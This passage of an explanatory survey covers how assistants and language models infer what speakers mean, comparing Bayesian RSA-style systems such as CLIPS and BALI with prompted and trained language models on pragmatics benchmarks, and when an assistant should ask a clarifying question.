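| Literal, random choice | – | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| People | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

The results were similar in a simulated household, where a person might put three plates on the table and ask for "the forks and knives". CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.37 from words alone and 0.25 from actions alone. However, Tan and colleagues designed the problems, and the simulated person working with the assistants followed the kind of joint plan that CLIPS assumes.

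The comparison with GPT-4V is also out of date. In *Theory of Mind in Action*, Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025) gave newer language models 20 problems made from the same puzzle layouts, without any separate model of the person. GPT-4o identified the person's intention in 50% of the problems when its prompt explained the game and walked through two scenarios. With seven worked examples of the reasoning and some extra rules, it reached 85%, while 52 human participants averaged 80%. On puzzles of this size, a well-prompted language model can do as well as people without using explicit Bayesian inference.

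CLIPS also scales poorly because it goes through every possible goal, plan and command. This works for four gems but not for everything a person might want to cook. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose the goals instead. Its system, BALI, starts from a vague wish such as "I want something sweet and healthy" and updates a list of likely dishes as the person fetches ingredients. The language model scores how well each action fits each dish and wish, and BALI searches a few steps ahead for the best sequence of actions.

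In 967 simulated cooking sessions, BALI took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps, compared with 11.4 to 13.4 for the baselines. Its best guess at the dish was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 56.7% for the strongest baseline. But the right dish was among its top three guesses 98% of the time, compared with at most 90% for the baselines, so its advantage seems to come from choosing actions that suit several likely dishes. When it could ask questions, its best guess was right 75% to 79% of the time, depending on the language model. NUS Computing's *From Frustrated Commands to Cooperative Partners* (2025) says that CLIPS can also ask for clarification, but Tan and colleagues leave this to future work.

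BALI differs greatly from RSA. It uses a language model to judge how well a goal and a person's words fit together, whereas RSA has an equation for how a person with a given goal chooses words.

Some systems that talk to people use RSA's speaker equation. In *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026), 114 people monitored four simulated drones with the help of spoken alerts. An RSA-based assistant could say just "battery low" if a briefing had led the person to expect trouble with that drone's battery, and "drone 3, battery low" if not. People understood the short alerts almost as reliably as the full ones, and those with the RSA-based assistant noticed more problems than those whose assistant always gave full alerts. The gain was largest when the briefing had covered few of the problems, although earlier simulations had predicted that the best-informed listeners would benefit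 most.

### When people do not speak as the model expects

Suppose a person says "bring me the blue one", and the objects are again the blue square, the blue circle and the green square. An assistant that assumes a high α, such as 10, gives the blue square a probability of 0.998. But if the person picks any true word at random, "blue" is equally likely for both blue objects, so the assistant is nearly certain but right only half the time. A literal assistant would also be right half the time, but it would correctly give each blue object a probability of 0.5, and so would have a reason to check first.

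The opposite mistake is to take someone literally when they are choosing their words to be informative. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse. They studied robots that learn what people want by watching them, and compared literal people, who pursue their goal, with "pedagogic" people, who act to inform a literal robot. Robots can also be literal or pedagogic, depending on which kind of person they assume they are watching, and each responds optimally to the kind it assumes.

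The proof covers any task in which the person and the robot have the same payoff. It shows that a literal robot with a pedagogic person never does worse than a pedagogic robot with a literal person. Pedagogic people adapt to the literal robot, so they do at least as well with it as literal people do. Literal people do at least as well with the literal robot as with the pedagogic one, because the literal robot is the best partner for them.

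The table applies this to the three objects and shows how often the assistant brings the right one, assuming that the person is equally likely to want each.

| | Person picks any true word | Person picks the most informative word |
|---|---|---|
| Literal assistant | 67% | 83% |
| Assistant that assumes a very high α | 67% | 100% |

As the proof requires, the literal assistant's mistake is less harmful (it is still right 83% of the time) than the other assistant's (67%). But the two mistakes involve different people, and informative people are easier to understand. For either kind of person, the assistant that assumes a high α is right at least as often as the literal one, so the proof doesn't show that assistants should be literal. In this example, the danger of assuming a high α is false certainty, which matters when a wrong action is harmful and the assistant could have checked.

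Milli and Dragan's data are a stronger reason for caution. They used an earlier experiment in which 60 people moved through a grid where some tile colours were safe and others lost them points. In half of the conditions, people were asked only to score well. In the other half, they were told that a learner would watch and that they would also earn the learner's points. A robot then had to infer which colours were safe. As expected, the pedagogic robot did worst with people who were not teaching. Even with people who were teaching, it did slightly worse than the literal robot, though the difference was not statistically significant.

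One reason is that people vary. The pedagogic model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the people in the teaching condition. But when Milli and Dragan simulated this mixture of people, the pedagogic robot was still 90% accurate and beat the literal one, so real people must also have departed from the model in other ways. These people were teaching by demonstration, and it may be safer to assume that people follow the pragmatic model when they use words. Most speakers in Franke and Degen's reference game fit RSA's pragmatic speaker, although they were choosing from a short list of messages.

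Defenders of explicit models can reply that an assistant could infer α along with the meaning instead of assuming how a person speaks, much as people adjust when they think a child is speaking. Suppose the assistant starts with even odds that the person is careful (α = 10) or picks true words at random. When it hears "blue", it gives the blue square a probability of only 0.67. If it then learns that the person wanted the circle, the odds shift to about 500 to one in favour of random choice, because a careful speaker would say "blue" for the circle only about once in a thousand times. Evidence of care builds up more slowly, because the odds in favour of a careful speaker only double each time the person says "circle" for the circle.

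This kind of learning works only if the assistant finds out what the person wanted. CLIPS does part of this learning by treating β as uncertain, but β describes how well people plan, not how they choose words. Milli and Dragan also found that a better model of people may not help. They gave the pedagogic robot a mixture of the literal and pedagogic models, which predicted people's behaviour far better than either model alone, but the robot's inferences were no more accurate. They explain that predicting behaviour and inferring goals are different tasks. For example, a model of speakers could get better at predicting "circle", which already identifies the object, but worse at predicting "blue", where the listener needs help.

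Adjusting α also cannot help when the person and the system are working with different alternatives. Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2026), in *PleaSQLarify*, give the example of someone who asks a company database "What products do we sell?" and expects a list of names. The system may instead show every column of the sales table. The person doesn't know this, so they have no reason to word the question to rule it out. An assistant that reasons from what the person could have said would then wrongly treat the omission as meaningful. Chan and colleagues built an interface that shows people the system's candidate interpretations and lets them narrow these down. In a study with twelve participants, it helped people notice interpretations of their requests that they had not anticipated.

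## Whether language models make these inferences

A language model can give the same answer as a pragmatic listener without reasoning about a speaker. If its training text often uses "some" where the writer meant "not all", the model could learn that link directly. It could also recall a rule from a linguistics textbook, or work out what the speaker would have said if "all" had been true, as RSA's listener does. All three methods can produce "not all", so a high score on a test of pragmatics shows only that a model's answers match people's. To learn more about how the model reaches its answers, researchers can check whether its interpretations fit its own answers about priors and what speakers would say.

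How a listener reaches an interpretation matters most when the speaker is unusual, because a listener who reasons about the speaker can adjust the interpretation, while a learned association between words and meanings gives the same one for everyone.

### How closely the answers match people's

*On the Same Wavelength?* uses a party game in which a speaker gives a clue for a number between 0 and 100 on a scale such as hot to cold. One person's clue for 70 was "early winter", and other people's guesses averaged 76.3. The study has 100 such problems, with 40 human guesses for each. The strongest models tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 2025, guessed almost as accurately as people. The guesses of the best model in each family typically correlated above 0.9 with people's average guesses, but the models' guesses varied less than people's.

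This lack of variation may explain why adding RSA did not make the guesses more accurate, since RSA has little probability to shift when a model is nearly certain of one number. RSA did help models give better clues. The system generated 32 candidate clues and favoured those most likely to lead a listener to the target. When people guessed from clues by Alibaba's Qwen3 32B, they missed the target by an average of 15.5 points if the clues were produced without RSA and 11.9 if they were produced with it, compared with 9.0 for human clues. When Qwen3 did the guessing, the RSA clues appeared to beat the human ones (an average miss of 7.7 against 9.9), so a model is not a reliable substitute for human listeners in this task.

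Newer models do well on multiple-choice tests. Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, tested eight models in English and Mandarin. The hardest questions used dialogue from two television comedies and covered humour, irony and remarks that break one of Grice's maxims to hint at something. In results published in November 2026, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored higher than native English speakers on humour (78% against 66%), irony (95% against 85%) and maxims (87% against 79%). In Mandarin, it scored higher than native speakers on humour and irony and one point lower on maxims. The human scores are rough because they come from only ten native speakers per language.

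Most of the other models scored below people, and all eight did worse on the television dialogue than on short scenarios written for testing. The models were also more likely than people to err by reading a remark literally. On Chinese irony, literal readings made up 76% of the models' errors and 15% of people's, though the gap was much smaller in English (54% against 45%).

Multiple-choice tests score a model on whether it picks the intended meaning, while RSA predicts how likely each meaning should seem. In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on this finer scale. They converted 258 psychology experiments into a common format and ran them on 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. They measured the match with R², the squared correlation between a model's average answers and people's. The best model reached 0.59 on the text experiments, which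 cover much more than pragmatics, compared with an estimated 0.93 between groups of people.

### Whether the answers come from reasoning about the speaker

Tsvilodub, Fränken and colleagues (2025) examined one such inference in *Non-literal Understanding of Number Words by Language Models*. They tested three models on statements about the prices of kettles, watches and laptops from Kao and colleagues' study of exaggeration, in which listeners infer whether a speaker is stating a price or expressing a feeling. The models took exaggerated prices too literally. They also treated round numbers as more exact than non-round ones, the opposite of what people do.

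The language models had the information needed to interpret exaggeration, but did not combine it as RSA would. Their estimates of how likely each price was correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.93. When Tsvilodub and colleagues put the models' estimates of prices and feelings into the RSA model of exaggeration, its predictions correlated with human interpretations at above 0.9. But the language models' own interpretations correlated with those predictions at 0.635 at most.

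The researchers then tried several ways to help. The table shows how well the resulting interpretations correlated with people's.

| Method | GPT-4o-mini | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 0.41 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Worked example of RSA's steps | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
| Worked example about usual prices only | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Worked example about the speaker's aims only | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
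| RSA equations, using the model's own estimates | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

The example about prices helped more than the one with all of RSA's steps, so the models may mainly have needed the information that toasters rarely cost $1,000. However, the price example also ends by estimating what the toaster cost, as the test did, whereas the full example ends by judging whether the buyer found it expensive. The equations did best, but Tsvilodub and colleagues fitted two of the equations' settings to human data, an advantage the prompts did not have.

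Newer models still differ from people on this task. In Wu and colleagues' 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers had an R² of 0.39 with those of the original participants, compared with 0.79 for a new group of 30 people. In one item, a friend asks Fred whether his new laptop was expensive, and he replies, "It cost $51." People gave the literal price a probability of about 19% and spread the rest over prices up to $1,001. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the literal price 100% every time, and GPT-5.2 gave it about 80% on average. Claude Opus 4.7 gave it at least 90% in half of its runs and rated every price equally in the other half. Wu and colleagues chose this item because the mismatch was severe, so it is not typical. The item also has no correct answer, and it is not absurd to take such an exact price literally.

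Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested more directly whether models reason about speakers, using a puzzle named after the philosopher G. E. Moore. The sentence "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could be true, yet it sounds absurd because people who assert something present themselves as believing it. A listener who considers only literal truth would find nothing wrong with it.

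In a study published in October 2026, Zheng and colleagues tested twelve models, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Like people, the models overall judged such sentences to make less sense than ordinary ones but more than contradictions. They also took the situation into account. When the speaker, Robin, read the first half aloud from a worksheet and then added her own comment, the share of "makes sense" answers for these sentences rose by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned in writing first. For ordinary sentences, it rose by only 15 and 6 points, respectively.

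The researchers then asked each model two sets of questions about twelve situations that Robin might be in. In one set, they asked how likely she was to say the sentence in each situation. In the other, they told the model that she had said it and asked how likely each situation was. In RSA, the second set of answers follows from the first, because a listener should consider only situations in which the speaker might have said those words.

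The models' answers about what a speaker would say were usually inconsistent with their answers about what could explain her saying it. Suppose Robin has seen good evidence that a glass walkway is safe but still believes that it isn't. Most of the models answered that she would not say "The walkway is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when told that she had said this kind of sentence, they accepted this kind of situation as a possible explanation. Zheng and colleagues tested each model with and without written reasoning, for a total of 24 cases. Answers about the speaker and answers about the explanation agreed across all twelve situations in only four of those cases. Written reasoning made models more likely to accept situations that their own answers about the speaker had ruled out. Claude Haiku 5.5 and the Qwen models mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning,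 which suggests that they were recalling the puzzle.

This is good evidence against RSA-like reasoning in this case, but models are more likely to recall the answer to a famous puzzle than the meaning of an everyday remark. Zheng and colleagues also note that larger commercial models may differ. People might fail the same test too, since few listeners in Franke and Degen's game reasoned as RSA's pragmatic listener does. In *On the Same Wavelength?*, models' written reasoning often did compare the clue with others the speaker could have given. Written reasoning is weak evidence for or against RSA-like reasoning, because it may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

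### Training models to consider alternatives

Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, asked whether models would understand people better if they learned to consider what a speaker would have said if they had meant something else. Their method needs no human-written examples. A model first writes short scenarios with questions about what somebody meant, then discards the half it is least confident in. It answers the remaining questions with instructions to consider what else the speaker could have said. The researchers then train the model on the answers it judges correct, leaving out the instructions so that it learns to consider these alternatives unprompted. A final round of reinforcement learning rewards correct answers.

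They also trained a control version the same way, but instructed it only to reason generally about what the speaker meant. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for Qwen3-14B, a model released in 2025.

| Test | Before training | Control | PragReST | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PragMega (irony, humour, indirect requests and others) | 81.7 | 84.6 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Ludwig (indirect answers that mean yes or no) | 82.7 | 84.3 | 86.5 | 86.2 |
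| MetoQA (one thing named to refer to another) | 71.8 | 76.2 | 80.3 | 80.0 |

PragReST raised the average score by 5.5 percentage points, but the control raised it by 3, so at most about half of the gain came from considering alternatives. Even that share is uncertain, because when Park and colleagues repeated the PragReST training three times, the average was 83.6, compared with 84.2 in the run shown and 81.7 for the control.

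The changes in errors support their explanation. On PragMega, cases where the model missed what the speaker was trying to do fell from 40 to 22, and overly literal readings fell from 30 to 15. Inferences that the context did not support did not become less common. A model can identify something else the speaker might have said and still draw the wrong conclusion from the fact that the speaker didn't say it.

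PragReST uses RSA's central comparison but not its equations, so the model does not calculate how likely a speaker would be to choose each alternative. Its success shows that language models can benefit from this kind of reasoning, but it does not show that they reason this way without such training.

### Withdrawing a mistaken inference

An assistant also has to notice when an inference that works for most people fails for a particular person. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a block-building game. An instruction might ask for a stack of three red blocks and then "a yellow stack" beside it. People usually assume the yellow stack should also have three blocks, since the speaker would otherwise have given a number.

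Each of two speakers gives the builder 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number. The missing detail always matches the previous structure when the speaker is Pragmatic Pia, but in only 4 of the 12 cases when the speaker is Literal Lisa. The builder sees the intended structure after each attempt, so it can learn to trust what Lisa says without filling in what she leaves out.

Bila and colleagues tested three models from 2025: GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. Without any examples, all three made the usual inference for 89% to 98% of Pia's incomplete instructions. With Lisa, GPT-5.1 made it 79% of the time and Gemini 70%, while Claude stayed at 92%.

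The models also rated their confidence from 1 to 4. For incomplete instructions, GPT-5.1's average rating was 0.6 points lower with Lisa than with Pia, compared with 0.28 for Gemini and 0.1 for Claude. Human builders' confidence dropped more than any model's. For complete instructions, the models' confidence stayed high with both speakers, so the drop did not reflect a general distrust of Lisa. Gemini's distrust tended to persist when it moved from Lisa to Pia, which was unusual among people.

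A builder that stops assuming three yellow blocks still doesn't know how many Lisa wants. It has to choose a number, so the sensible thing is to ask her.

### When to ask instead

A question is worth asking if the expected loss from guessing is greater than the cost of the question. Suppose a correct action earns B points, a mistake loses L points, a question costs c points, and the answer always settles the matter. If the assistant gives its best guess a probability of p, it should ask when:

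(1 − p) × (B + L) > c

The left-hand side is the chance of being wrong multiplied by the difference in value between success and failure. In a second version of the block game, Bila and colleagues gave 10 points for a correct structure and deducted 10 for a wrong one and 5 for a question. A builder should therefore ask when its confidence is below 75%. If a wrong structure lost 100 points instead, the builder should ask when its confidence is below about 95%.

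The same rule applies to the blue square and the blue circle. Under the game's scoring, a listener who assumes an α of 1 gives the square a probability of 0.6 and should ask which object the speaker means. A listener who assumes an α of 10 gives it a probability of 0.998 and should act. When two goals are equally likely, the listener doesn't always need to ask, because one action may serve both. For example, unlocking a particular door may help someone reach either of two gems.

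A builder that knew both speakers would never question Pia and always question Lisa, because Pia's omissions are always safe to fill in. With Lisa, making the usual inference loses an average of 3.3 points per incomplete instruction, while asking her earns 5. None of the models learned to treat the two speakers differently in this way. The table gives the average number of questions for each set of 20 instructions.

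| Model | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

GPT-5.1 had shown the clearest loss of confidence in Lisa, but it never asked her anything. Gemini asked about nearly every missing detail, including Pia's, and lost almost 60 points per set by doing so. Some early questions to Pia make sense, since the builder has to find out what she is like, but 11.75 out of 12 is far too many. In a related experiment with people, the 40 who asked at least one question did so in 37% of Lisa's trials and 27.5% of Pia's. They lost no points for asking and received no answers, so the comparison is loose.

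The rule for asking also depends on p being accurate, and models may be too sure of their interpretations. When Wu and colleagues repeatedly gave models the same items, GPT-5.2's answers showed 72% of the variability found among people, compared with 38% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 10% for Claude Opus. Disagreement between people differs from one person's doubt, but an assistant that gives $51 a probability of 100% has no reason to ask Fred what he meant.

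Training can also affect how readily models ask questions. Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, cite evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which commonly trains models on people's ratings, makes them less likely to ask follow-up questions. The paper describes an early attempt to teach models to ask, using simulated users. One model plays a person with a detailed background and makes a request, such as asking for a recipe. A second model, which is not shown the background, asks questions. GPT-4, which is shown it, writes an ideal answer.

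For each pairing of a person and a request, the researchers simulate ten conversations and keep the one that makes the ideal answer most probable. They then train the questioning model on these conversations and repeat the process. After two rounds, the trained model's answers won 72% of comparisons with the original model's. The training has to include final answers as well as questions, because a model trained only on questions gets worse at answering.

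Andukuri and colleagues did not penalize the model for asking questions, and they set the length of each training conversation in advance. The model therefore learns what to ask, but not when a question is useful enough to justify interrupting the user.
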